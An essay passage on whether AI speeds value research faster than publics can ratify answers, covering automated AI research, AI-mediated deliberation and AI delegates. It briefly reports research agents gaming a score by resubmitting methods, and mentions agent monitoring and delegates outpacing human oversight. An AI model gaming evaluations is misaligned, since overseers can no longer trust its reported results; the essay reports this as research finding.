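In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. For every workday of human labour, the research organisation was running its AI agents for 3.1 workdays. This figure measures how long the agents ran rather than what they found, and OpenAI warns that the overall pace of research probably won't keep up with such metrics. In the previous six months, a person had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Very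 little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's published index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is the level just below full autonomy, at which Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Anthropic calculated the share from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's cautions that no standard method exists for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

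Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls that share the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The share doesn't directly measure how much faster the work gets done. By Amdahl's law, if 26% of a process took no time and the rest stayed the same, the whole process would run only 1.35 times as fast. The true effect is probably larger, because Claude also collaborates on most of the remaining work. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The company thinks the real gain was somewhat lower.

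An experiment from August 2026 comes closer to value research because its subject was how AI systems ought to behave. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built AI agents that read the literature, proposed a way to train a small model out of a bad behaviour, tried it for about half an hour and used the score to plan the next attempt. Five agents at a time worked on each of ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, for up to 48 hours. The agents' best method for each failure also improved the model's score on a test they had never seen.

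For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to propose their own method. On the seven failures the researchers covered, the agents overtook the best human idea after about six hours on average. The agents cost roughly $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. They also caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for instance by resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

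The agents received their definitions of bad behaviour in a list, which describes sycophancy as caving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth. By that definition, an AI carer fails if it goes along with a widow's belief that her husband is alive. The agents might be able to train it out of the habit in two days, but the nursing home's original question was whether it should lose the habit, and whoever wrote the definition had already answered that.

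The company-wide figures are similarly limited, because they cover only code, experiments and other work on building AI systems. None of them measures how much faster anyone produces or tests answers about what is good, right or fair, so they support claim (3) only if gains in AI research carry over to research on values.

### Will philosophy gain less?

Wei Dai doubts that humans are very good at philosophy, and he doubts that AI will help them with it as much as with technology. He thinks AI helps most or earliest with the activities people understand best in computational or mathematical terms, such as scientific computation, proofs and chess. He expects moral philosophy to be among the last to benefit, because people find it hard to say what they are doing when they try to work out their values, or even how they would recognise a correct answer.

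A chess program can learn from millions of games because the rules determine who won. No such rule exists for the millions of arguments a language model can write about lying to people with dementia. A lack of arguments was never the main problem, so current models' fluency in philosophy may make Dai's point easier to miss.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about AI safety research in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They distinguish crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts agree on the right answer, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. Others are hard because human judgment about them is systematically flawed. An AI system trained on such a task using human approval learns to produce work that people approve of, so its remaining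 mistakes are the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. Physics has recovered from errors of judgment because later experiments exposed them, but psychology, whose hypotheses are harder to test, has recovered less well.

Bowkis and colleagues discuss whether a new AI system is safe, but much of value research is fuzzy in the same sense, and its experiments are often less decisive. If the home adopts a bad rule on lying, there is no visible failure. Residents may seem content, and those who would have objected may no longer be able to.

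Some people who work on alignment think Dai overestimates the difference, and they may be right about parts of the work. Measuring whether residents are calmer an hour after hearing the truth is an ordinary empirical task. Checking whether a rule contradicts itself, or finding a case its drafters forgot, is closer to mathematics than to wisdom. AI could greatly speed up these parts even if nobody ever learns to recognise a correct theory of honesty.

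How much this would matter depends on how large those parts are, and Amdahl's law applies here too. Suppose AI does 80% of value research ten times faster and people must do the rest. Research as a whole then goes 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, times faster and produces about 14 answers a year instead of 40. The gap still grows by about 7 a year. If AI can speed up only 40% of the work, research produces about 6 answers a year, fewer than the 7.3 that the parliament can now ratify, so no gap opens. In this example, research and ratification start at the same rate, and AI does its share of each ten times faster, so the gap grows only if AI speeds up a larger share of research than of ratification. That seems likely for measuring and drafting, but much less certain for judging which answer is right.

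If Dai is right, claim (4) may therefore be false, but that would be little comfort. Technology would keep raising new questions, such as what rights digital minds should have, and the public would be waiting for answers instead of receiving them faster than it could consider them.

### Answers that need no approval

Many results of value research don't need to be put to a vote, such as a finding that care home residents prefer an AI carer with a slower voice, or a philosopher's discovery that two arguments for honesty are the same argument. Legislatures also approve general rules and leave the details to others. If parliament ratifies the principle that an AI carer may deceive a resident only as a last resort, each home can work out hundreds of cases without going back to parliament.

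In the illustrative figures, the parliament can ratify 7.3 answers a year. If research delivers 40 answers a year in total and fewer than about 18% of them need ratification, the gap doesn't grow. That share may fall as research speeds up, since much of the extra output might be details that don't need ratification.

A public could leave most answers to officials and consider only the few that matter most. Anthropic already rations human attention in a similar way. One of its monitoring systems flags about 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work each week, according to Mint. Automated review handles nearly all of them, and about 50 reach a human.

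This would work well for slower voices, but less well where the whole dispute is about a detail. Two homes could both accept that lying is a last resort, yet one might think ten minutes of crying justifies a lie while the other never accepts any distress as enough. Somebody also has to pick the 50 cases, and a company sorting its own transcripts can decide alone what counts as serious. When citizens disagree about which questions are theirs to decide, the sorting needs ratification too, though perhaps only once every few years.

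The objection is a good reason to distrust any large estimate of the gap, including 33 a year. But a gap would remain, because the few questions left after the sorting would be the ones people care about most, and those probably take longest. A simple count gives the rights of digital minds the same weight as the wording of one home's rule.

### Forty answers to four questions

Research might also produce rival answers to the same question rather than a settled one. If the 40 answers a year were ten answers to each of four questions, the public would have only four choices to make each year, fewer than the 7.3 the parliament can handle.

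Each choice would be harder, though. If the public takes 18 months instead of 12 to compare ten well-argued rules on lying, the whole process takes 19.2 months, or 1.6 years, and the parliament ratifies 8/1.6 = 5 answers a year, which is still enough to keep up. But if people can follow only four questions at once, and each takes them 1.5 years, they will settle 4/1.5, or about 2.7 a year, and fall behind even though research is raising no more questions than before.

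AI makes this kind of crowding easy, because anyone who dislikes a proposal can ask a model for a respectable argument for a different one. Nokhiz and colleagues found that models contradicted themselves when a moral scenario was reworded, so those models could produce arguments for several different proposals without anyone intending it.

Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI systems with the same weights, data and training may produce more correlated work than human researchers do. A council that receives ten submissions in favour of the same rule would normally take their agreement as evidence that the rule is sound, but if all ten came from one model, the other nine add little to the first. The experiment by Chen and colleagues offers weak evidence of this correlation, since the variety of methods that the agents proposed stayed flat or declined slightly as their scores rose. However, the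 agents were also reading each other's results, which would also tend to reduce variety.

Claim (4) is about answers that research has made available, but an answer with nine equally well-defended rivals is better described as a proposal. So if AI mostly produces more rival answers, the claim is wrong as stated, and the delay comes from choosing among answers rather than approving one. Either way, the home's residents still have no accepted rule.

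### Who gains from an unratified answer

An answer can be useful to whoever has it long before a public approves it. Suppose the company that sells the AI carer discovers from its own records that residents settle faster if the system answers in a dead spouse's voice. The company can build this into the next version, and the council can't object to a practice it hasn't heard of. By the time the council finds out, 40 homes may depend on the feature. Councillors would then have to take it away from residents who seem happier with it, which is much harder than refusing it at the start.

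The companies that develop the strongest models have a further advantage, because their staff can use a model before the public can, and can use more of it. According to OpenAI, by mid-August 2026 its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computation a day at customer prices, and its heaviest users more than $7,000. No residents' association could match that spending. The agents in the August experiment cost only about $4 an hour, so price is not always the obstacle, but an association would still need someone who knew what to ask and had access to the records.

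*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends keeping frontier AI available to many parties, within and across countries, to prevent an extreme concentration of power. Wider access would make the contest between the association and the company fairer by helping the association answer the company's arguments. It would also increase the number of answers waiting to be ratified.

When only seven of 40 answers can go on the agenda, whoever chooses the seven has power. The company could publish only the findings that suit it, and a minister could take up only the questions on which the government expects to win. The delay also benefits people who prefer things as they are, without their having to do any research. A home that saves money by leaving its night shift to a machine can tell every critic that the public has not yet decided, and this could remain true for years.

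## Using AI to speed up human deliberation

If AI also sped up public decisions, the home that leaves its night shift to a machine could not use public indecision as an excuse for long. *AI mediation* is the use of a language model to summarise views, draft common statements or moderate discussion among people who still decide for themselves. These tools can save months of staff work, but people disagree about whether they can also reduce the hours participants need.

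### Reading, sorting and translating

The Irish Citizens' Assembly received more than 13,000 submissions on abortion. Reading them all at ten minutes each would have taken one person almost 2,200 hours, more than a working year. The staff saved this time by drawing a random sample. A language model could have summarised all the submissions overnight, which would hardly have shortened the process but would have widened its coverage, perhaps to include an argument that no expert had thought of.

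Many public bodies would also not read everything without such a tool. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) gives the example of Fort Collins, Colorado, which used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed land-use question. He thinks no city government could have done this before.

An AI summary produced overnight may leave out unusual arguments. Enríquez and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which language models' summaries systematically underrepresented minority views and changed with the order of the contributions. Weinberg imagines 10,000 comments on a transit plan, 200 of them about its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary could put these under a general heading such as "community impact" without anyone noticing. Officials can check for this by reading a sample of the comments themselves, but that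 takes up some of the time they saved.

Platforms such as Polis, which Taiwan has used for years, rely less on summaries because participants vote on one another's statements. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) describes the votes as a table with a row for each participant and a column for each idea. A cell is 1 if the participant approves of the idea, 0 if she does not, and blank if nobody has asked her. With 10,000 participants and 2,000 ideas, the table has 20 million cells. If each person votes on 50 ideas, they fill 2.5% of it. The software has to estimate the rest and choose which ideas to show each participant next.

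The software then has to decide which ideas to show everyone. Suppose it has room for three. Of 100 participants, 70 approve of ideas A, B and C, and the other 30 approve only of D. If the software shows the three most popular ideas, A, B and C, 30 people see nothing they support. If it shows A, B and D, everyone sees at least one idea they approve of. Grossi wants designers to define fair representation explicitly and then find algorithms that achieve it. He says that virtually no research has examined which algorithms these platforms should use. Polis is fast because it groups opinions while people are still voting, but that speed doesn't help the 30 people if the software shows only A, B and C.

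AI translation can save time both in preparing legal texts and in live discussion. The EU's AI Act took seven months to go through legal revision, translation into 24 languages and final votes. A model could draft the translations in a day, but all the versions have equal legal force, so lawyers would still have to check each one. In a live discussion a mistake matters less, because the listener can ask what the speaker meant. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* lists translation, transcription, captions and scheduling as tasks that organisers can automate with almost no harm to the deliberation, since participants learn little from doing them. Live translation might also reduce the hours the night-shift worker needs if she speaks the language of the hearing poorly.

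### The Habermas Machine

In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts statements a divided group can endorse. It works as follows for each question.

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion, for instance on whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a set of candidate group statements, perhaps 32 of them.
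3. A second model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if counting an election and shows the leading statements to the group, whose members rank them.
5. The members write critiques of the winning statement.
6. The system uses the critiques to draft and select revised statements in the same way. The members rank these too, and finally choose between the first winner and the revised one.

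The count in step 4 makes a difference. Suppose five families discuss the rule on lying. Statement A lets the AI carer lie whenever this calms a resident, B allows it only as a last resort, and C forbids it. The second model predicts these rankings:

| Number of families | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | B | C |
| 2 | C | B | A |
| 1 | B | A | C |

Only one of the five families puts B first, but three prefer B to A and three prefer B to C. The system can use the Schulze method, which picks a statement that beats every other one head to head, so it would show B to the group. When the researchers removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, this simulated election did the most to produce statements that groups endorsed.

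Like the infallible forecaster, the second model predicts what people would prefer before they have said so, but it can be wrong. The old objection to the forecaster doesn't apply here, because the members see the statement, criticize it and can reject it.

In the 2024 experiments, which involved 5,734 people, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and groups became less divided. The researchers repeated the result with a demographically representative sample of the British population. The machine wrote a statement in seconds, compared with several minutes for human mediators.

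The few minutes saved are useful but small compared with the rest of the procedure. A round takes about 15 minutes and the machine's work takes seconds, so people spend almost all of the round writing, reading and ranking. By Amdahl's law, a faster model would hardly shorten it. The larger gain would come from running many groups at once, because one system could serve 1,000 groups that would otherwise need 1,000 mediators, although each participant would still spend 15 minutes on each question.

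In their January 2026 review of AI mediation, Tessler and colleagues treat the quality of the mediation as less important than the chance to make deliberation quicker, fairer and larger. They also report two findings that complicate the hope for speed. Groups approved more strongly of statements revised after a round of critiques, even after the researchers accounted for the extra time and effort involved, so cutting that round would save minutes but lose some agreement. The revised statements also gave minority views too much weight, whereas the first statements had weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers.

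The designers can change such weights. An earlier version could favour the statement with the highest total approval, or the one that the most dissatisfied member disliked least. The first rule suits a home that wants most families content, and the second suits one that worries about the family with the strongest objection. Whoever sets the rule therefore makes a value judgment before the families write anything.

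Most of the other trials that Enríquez and colleagues describe measured the quality of discussion, not its length. In one, from 2023, a model suggested more tactful wording to people arguing about politics, which improved their conversations without shifting their views on policy. In another, a tool that recommended comments to users of a participation platform increased the number who took part. Enríquez also tested a chatbot that asked people to explain their position but added no information, and they held less extreme views afterwards. These results are good reasons to use the tools, but improving a conversation can also make it longer.

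### An afternoon in Taiwan

Taiwan held the best-documented national deliberation of this kind on 23 March 2024. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, the organisers texted 200,000 random numbers and received 1,760 valid responses. From these they chose a sample that matched the population by age, gender and region. The 447 people who took part met online for one afternoon, in 44 groups, to discuss how large platforms should deal with false information and deepfakes.

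Stanford's software moderated the groups by keeping time, setting the speaking order, encouraging quiet members and producing live transcripts. The participants' afternoon was no shorter, but the organisers didn't have to find and train 44 moderators. Participedia's *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (2024) adds that each group chose two questions for the experts. That makes 88 questions, which the ministry's account condenses into ten concerns.

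Audrey Tang, then the minister, says that the policies became law two months after the assembly and that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94% throughout 2025. But the cabinet approved a draft anti-fraud act on 9 May, and the legislature did not pass it until 12 July, almost four months after the assembly. That is still fast compared with the Irish, French, American or European cases. The act may well explain much of the fall in scams, although a count of fraudulent advertisements would miss any fraudsters who had moved to private messages.

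It is harder to tell how much the assembly itself contributed. The ministry says that the event's findings "correspond to" the draft act, which is weaker than saying that they produced it. According to Participedia, about 85% of participants supported stronger self-regulation by platforms. The act instead imposes legal duties on platforms, though many participants probably wanted both. Opinions also changed little. Support for making platforms use new technology to identify AI-generated content rose by 2.6 percentage points, to 89%. The assembly seems to have mostly confirmed existing agreement on a problem that almost everyone wanted the government to fix, so a rule on lying to people with dementia would be a harder test.

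In Japan, advocates call the approach "broad listening" and claim that with AI it is quicker than parliamentary debate. Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer, campaigned on broad listening and won a seat in the upper house in July 2025. In an *Interview with Nikkei Asia* (2025), Tang says the organisers look for statements that bridge neighbouring positions until only two positions are left, and then for one that bridges those two. Tang calls this final statement the "uncommon ground".

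The claim that broad listening is faster than parliamentary debate is fair if it compares the minutes a model needs to sort opinions with the weeks a parliament spends debating them. But sorting and debating are different jobs, and the Taiwanese dates are a better comparison. The expert committee that advised on the reading materials met on 6 February, so the assembly took at least 46 days to prepare, while the legislature dealt with the act in 64 days. The assembly was therefore not much faster, and it didn't replace the legislature, since the advertisements only became illegal once the legislature had voted. Anno's seat in parliament is evidence that some voters like being listened to in this way.

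Taiwan's government website Join also shortens a different delay, without using AI. If a proposal there gets 5,000 signatures, the responsible ministry has to reply. People can therefore get an official answer without waiting for a party to adopt their proposal, though the ministry may still reject it.

### What the laboratories asked the public

AI companies have asked the public how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals through Polis. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting list. This model performed as well as the company's standard one on tests of language and mathematics and showed less social bias. The effect on the company's product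 was small. In March 2024, about five months after publishing the experiment, Anthropic said that it had added one of the resulting principles, on respect for the rights of people with disabilities, to Claude's constitution.

OpenAI funded outside teams to design public processes, and one team produced the best evidence that these can be fast. In *Democratic Policy Development Using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), Andrew Konya, Lisa Schirch and colleagues combined online discussion, software that looked for points of agreement across political divides, and a language model that turned those points into policy clauses. Experts and members of the public then revised the draft, and the public voted on it. The team ran the process three times in the United States to write guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information and wars. A run took two weeks, involved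 more than 1,500 people and cost around $10,000. Support for the resulting guidelines ranged from 75% to 81%.

In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge model responses and compared their views with its Model Spec. They mostly agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed some passages where they disagreed. Meta had used a more deliberative process in October 2023, when 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed ten questions about chatbots. They met by video in groups of ten, moderated by the same Stanford software as in Taiwan. According to Stanford CDDRL, a research centre on democracy, the questions included whether chatbots should be human-like and whether users should be allowed to have romantic relationships with them.

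Two weeks is far shorter than the 29 months the Irish process took. A council that wanted a rule for AI carers could use Konya's method to get a draft, with evidence of public support, before its next meeting. Part of the time saved comes from the software, which does work that would take a team of officials months. But these exercises were also quick because no participant could block anything, no law required a waiting period, and nobody had to obey the result. The companies chose the questions, invited the participants and decided which answers to use.

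They were therefore much closer to research than to ratification. A guideline that 80% of 1,500 people support is a very promising proposal, but the model's other users have not yet had a chance to object to it, and on Christiano's view they cannot see that anyone has treated them as equals. A legislature could fix this by debating the guideline and voting on it, but the process would then take longer than two weeks.

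### Can the thinking be compressed?

Enríquez and colleagues want AI to make information easier to access but not to intervene in the thinking itself, which they argue cannot be shortened without losing its value. They cite *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021), which studied a long weekend of deliberation near Dallas.

The study does not test whether deliberation can be compressed, because everyone who deliberated had the same amount of time. A test would require giving some people a weekend and others an evening or a month. The study does show that a weekend of deliberation can change opinions a great deal. Support among Democrats for a government-funded bond for every newborn child fell from 62% to 21%. Members of each party also rated the other party 13 or 14 points more warmly afterwards, on a scale of 0 to 100.

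If anything, these results make deliberation look easier to shorten. The participants discussed 47 proposals on five subjects, in 90-minute sessions that alternated between small groups and questions to experts. If each subject took one session of each kind, participants who changed their minds about immigration did so after three hours of discussion. The Irish Assembly spent 80 hours on abortion, but it also had to write a ballot paper and make recommendations, so the comparison is rough. Three hours is still much less than most defenders of slow deliberation would have guessed.

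Fishkin and colleagues report that in earlier deliberative polls, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. So even an excellent AI-written briefing might not change the daughter's opinions without the discussion. This finding fits the advice from Enríquez and colleagues, though it doesn't show how long the discussion has to be.

Their advice would save a moderate amount of time. Suppose the night-shift worker spends five of her 12 hours finding and reading information and seven discussing the rule and making up her mind. If AI halves the time she spends finding and reading information, she needs 9.5 hours. At an hour a week, she is ready two and a half weeks sooner.

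The two parts are harder to separate than this suggests, because deciding what matters in a pile of documents is part of thinking about them. DemocracyNext acknowledges that a first-pass summary does some of the work that participants could have done, but says this may be worth it if they then question the summary. It objects much more strongly to outsourcing sensemaking or facilitation, which it says removes the activity that makes the exercise deliberation.

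DemocracyNext argues that assemblies train citizens to listen, argue and tolerate conflict, and that people lose these abilities without practice. It proposes judging a tool by whether people keep the ability once the tool is gone, as people who practise with an abacus can still do arithmetic without one. Taiwan's automated moderator is a doubtful case by this standard, because the members of its 44 groups did their own talking but didn't have to learn how to draw out a shy neighbour or stop a talkative one. Without the software, though, most of them would probably have spent the afternoon on something that trained these abilities even less.

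"Cannot be compressed" might also refer to elapsed time rather than hours worked. A worker who needs 12 hours could spend them in one weekend or over 12 weeks. The slower schedule gives her time to talk to colleagues, sleep on an argument and notice if she no longer believes it. It is more plausible that she needs this time than that she needs more hours, but the Dallas weekend is poor evidence for it, since all the discussion there took place within four days.

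### Alone with the machine

Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, raises a more basic objection in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM. He imagines people in separate pods who make policy by writing, ranking and criticising, but who interact only with the Habermas Machine and never with each other. Sætra thinks this should not be called deliberation. He says that quarrels and emotional reactions help people understand what others value, and that people who use a machine to avoid this friction also miss the most important part of deliberating.

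He also points out that the 2024 experiments measured agreement but not whether participants came to trust or respect one another. A group might endorse a statement because its members understood each other, or because the statement was vague enough for everybody. The statement that lying is acceptable "only as a last resort" could easily win agreement by being vague, since the homes that disagreed about ten minutes of crying could all endorse it and still disagree. The Dallas study measured participants' feelings towards their opponents, and a future trial of the machine could do the same.

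Sætra's objection goes too far if it makes conversation a condition of all deliberation. Manin's listeners, for instance, never have to talk to one another. His objection to the pods would be that they have no speeches. The daughter who wants her mother to hear the truth never listens to a son defending a kind lie, and he never has to answer her. Both see a paragraph that the machine wrote to be acceptable to them. Enríquez and colleagues similarly worry that a tool that writes the agreement may end up replacing the people, so they prefer software that finds agreement among statements people wrote themselves.

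The designers could deal with much of this by showing each participant the best opposing opinion, in its author's own words, before the critiques. This might add five minutes to a round. The process would still be far quicker than a weekend of deliberation in a hotel, and participants would exchange reasons. It would take an experiment to find out whether this also produces the respect that Sætra wants.

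### Would the people who lose accept it?

Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tried something similar. They built a system in which an AI interviews people for 45 minutes each about their lives and their views on three workplace policies, such as raising the minimum wage. A model then predicts how strongly each person would support a proposal and places them on a map of opinions. Users can correct their own position and click on other people to hear recordings of them describing their experiences. The team collected more than 90 interviews in two days, with nearly 70 hours of conversation. One human interviewer would have needed almost two working weeks for this, but each interviewee still had to talk for 45 minutes.

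In an experiment with 181 online workers, all faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who had explored the map found the process more legitimate, trusted it more, and saw other participants as more rational and more worthy of respect. They did not consistently become more curious about the others or more willing to engage with them, partly because the map also made the divisions visible.

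This is encouraging evidence about losers' consent, and it partly supports Sætra, because hearing from other people helped. But the sample was small, and the decisions didn't affect anyone's wages. People who accept losing a hypothetical decision may still resent losing a real one. The experiment also compared only versions of an AI-run process, so it doesn't show how participants would have felt about the same decision if people had run the process.

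Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch's *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) reports a survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany. Respondents read descriptions of the same deliberative tasks, carried out by either AI or humans. They were less willing to take part when AI did the work, and they expected the deliberation to be worse. These differences were smaller among people who thought that AI benefits society and larger among those who worried about its risks. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn of a new divide, in which people who distrust AI stay away from the forums that use it.

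The two results are compatible because Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked people what they expected of a process they had not tried, while Fulay and colleagues asked people who had just used one. Participants in the 2024 experiments also rated the machine's statements as less biased than those of human mediators. Experience may therefore reduce the distrust, but only among people who agree to take part. If the son who opposes all lying also refuses to talk to a chatbot about it, the home will hear less from the person whose consent it most needs. Providing a human interviewer for those who ask for one would be slower but probably worth it.

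People could also trust AI too much. Sætra worries that people who see a machine as neutral will stop examining what it writes. If everyone accepted a statement because a computer produced it, they would agree quickly but ratify it only weakly.

### Which delays would disappear

Weinberg believes that the technology for deliberation at the scale of a state or a continent already exists, and that public institutions are the obstacle. They lack staff who understand the tools, their purchasing rules favour vendors whose contracts they cannot enforce, and they rarely audit the software. No international standard defines a trustworthy summary. He writes that the gap between what the tools can do and what political systems can responsibly use grows every month. The mismatch described in claim (3) therefore also occurs within the proposed remedy.

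Weinberg argues from experience and doesn't survey institutions, so he doesn't say how long they take to adopt a tool. But a council that spent nine months buying and testing software to save six months on one consultation would lose three months, and would gain time only by using the software again. The delay therefore comes mostly from getting started, and councils could share that work by using open-source tools, as Weinberg recommends. He also wants organisers to return each summary to the participants for correction before it goes to decision-makers. This would add perhaps a week, and it would give the 200 people from the immigrant neighbourhood a chance to notice that the summary had left them out.

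The Irish process suggests how much time AI could save a competent institution. Cutting the staff work to 22 days would have shortened the process from 29 months to about 22 months. Skipping the summer break or holding the weekends closer together would also have shortened it, but neither requires AI. AI would not have shortened the campaign or the court challenges. In the silica case, where staff work took up most of 18 years, AI might have saved a decade.

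To save much more time in Ireland, the government would have had to replace the Assembly's five weekends and 80 hours of work with something like Taiwan's afternoon. That could have cut nearly 190 more days, leaving about 16 months, but the evidence doesn't show what the country would have lost. None of the experiments above randomly assigned people to a faster or slower version of the same deliberation. The closest comparison is between the Habermas Machine's two rounds. The second won more approval than the first, but both fitted into a quarter of an hour.

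A proper trial would not be very hard to run. Researchers could recruit 900 people to decide on the rule about lying and split them into three equal groups. The first group would get 12 hours in one weekend, the second would get 12 hours spread over 12 weeks, and the third would get six hours in one weekend with an AI tutor to answer their questions. Six months later, the researchers could ask everyone what they remembered, whether they had changed their minds again, and whether those who had lost the vote still accepted the result. If the first two groups gave similar answers, a council could safely hold its hearings closer together. If the third group did as well as the others, poor explanation would account for part of the worker's 12 hours.

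## Ratifying by AI delegate, in advance or after the fact

The night-shift worker's 12 hours are hard to reduce because she has to do the thinking herself and finish before the rule takes effect. Some proposals drop one of these conditions. An AI delegate could do the thinking for her. Or she could do it at another time, by approving limits before the answers arrive or by reviewing a rule already in force. All of these would save time, but they raise the question of what the public would have approved, and when.

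### A permit nobody had time to oppose

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, expect AI systems to act much faster than human regulators can respond. In their example, a powerful company's AI system obtains permits for an infrastructure project before the large number of people it will displace can respond democratically.

One remedy is an AI regulator that predicts what the population would approve from the preferences people have already stated. Edelman and colleagues consider this only part of a solution, because such a regulator lacks accountability and assumes that people's preferences stay the same as circumstances change. A stated preference also leaves out the reason for it. If a resident once said in a survey that she opposed building near the river, her answer doesn't show whether she feared floods or liked the view, so the regulator can't use it to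 predict what she would think of a site uphill.

Edelman and colleagues would instead give AI delegates a structured record of what people value and how those values relate to one another. When the company's system applied for the permit, the residents' delegates could immediately negotiate limits on the project without polling anyone, and justify each concession by the residents' values. This is a research programme rather than a working system. One open question is how the delegates could remain legitimate when they act too fast for humans to oversee them in real time.

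### Building a moral graph

The record Edelman and colleagues describe in most detail is a *moral graph*, a map of people's values with arrows pointing from each value to one that people consider wiser. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman built one with a sample of 500 Americans representative by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes.

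Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl who was considering an abortion asked what she should do. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider when answering. Many people begin with a slogan, so the model asked what they had paid attention to when making a similar choice, or what someone they admired would pay attention to.

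Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a set of such criteria that a person applies together and that matter to them beyond the choice at hand. Someone choosing a restaurant to meet an old friend needs it to be open, which is only a practical matter, but her wish for a place that allows an intimate conversation reflects something she values.

In the nursing home, a daughter might begin with "never lie to my mother". When the model asks what she pays attention to in their conversations, she might say she looks for signs that people still treat her mother as someone who can bear bad news. A son who favours kind lies might look for signs of panic. An AI carer could not follow both the daughter's rule and the son's, but it could watch for both kinds of sign.

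To compare the values, GPT-4 wrote short stories about a fictional person who moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether that person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues call the person wiser if learning to choose by the new value means they no longer need the old one, because the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it against something else. If most participants agreed that the person had become wiser, the graph gained an arrow between the two values. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

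PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to order web pages, then ranked the values. A value rises further when people judge it wiser than a highly ranked value than when they judge it wiser than a low-ranked one. On the abortion question, "informed autonomy" ranked first, though it ranked slightly lower under a simple vote count. It was the value that women who had faced the decision expressed most often, and nobody had to name these women as experts beforehand. The finding is promising for the nursing home, where few people have sat with a resident through a bad morning. But it rests on little data, since the value came up in only about 13 of 60 conversations (22%).

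### What 89% of participants agreed with

Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants their own value and two neighbours, one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% agreed that theirs had ended up in a fair position. Edelman and colleagues describe this result more broadly, saying that 89% agreed that both the process and the output were fair, even if their own value did not win. Participants weren't judging the other 82 values or the behaviour of any chatbot trained on the graph. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask whether an appropriate group had taken part, or what people thought of a model that followed the result.

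The figure is still impressive for a subject like abortion, but GPT-4 wrote the stories, and a good storyteller can make almost any change of mind look like growth. Klingefjord and colleagues don't know how much this swayed people. It would help to have the model also write each story in reverse, with the person moving back to the old value, and see whether a majority called that wiser too.

The method also gives no answer when the arrows form a circle, with A wiser than B, B wiser than C, and C wiser than A. The trial produced one small circle, and its arrows were left out. Klingefjord and colleagues expect more circles on questions where one side can gain only if another loses, and suggest voting on these or training separate models for different groups. The permit may well be such a question, because the company wants the land and the residents live on it. A delegate might find a route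 that spares the houses, but if there isn't one, the graph is least useful in the case meant to show why it is needed.

So the residents would have approved a description of what they pay attention to when they choose, some time before the company applied. They would not have approved the permit or the terms their delegate accepted. Approving the description might be enough to let the delegate object on their behalf, since a wrong objection delays the company by a few weeks. A council could reasonably grant that power based on a 15-minute interview, but it should want much more before letting the delegate consent, because people lose their homes if it consents wrongly.

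### When the delegate drifts

The main objection to a delegate that can consent for people is that its picture of their values will become inaccurate. People may change while the record stays the same. A record of American views on same-sex marriage from 1996, for example, would have been out of date by 2011. The delegate may also add conclusions of its own. Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a superintelligent system could extend a moral graph with new values and arrows, which people might then be able to check.

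Suppose that each new conclusion has a 98% chance of being one the residents would endorse, and that each builds on the one before. If the errors are independent, the chance that a chain of 35 conclusions contains no mistake is

0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49

A delegate could produce such a chain in seconds. Residents who wanted to check every step might need weeks, and the delegate would then be no faster than they are.

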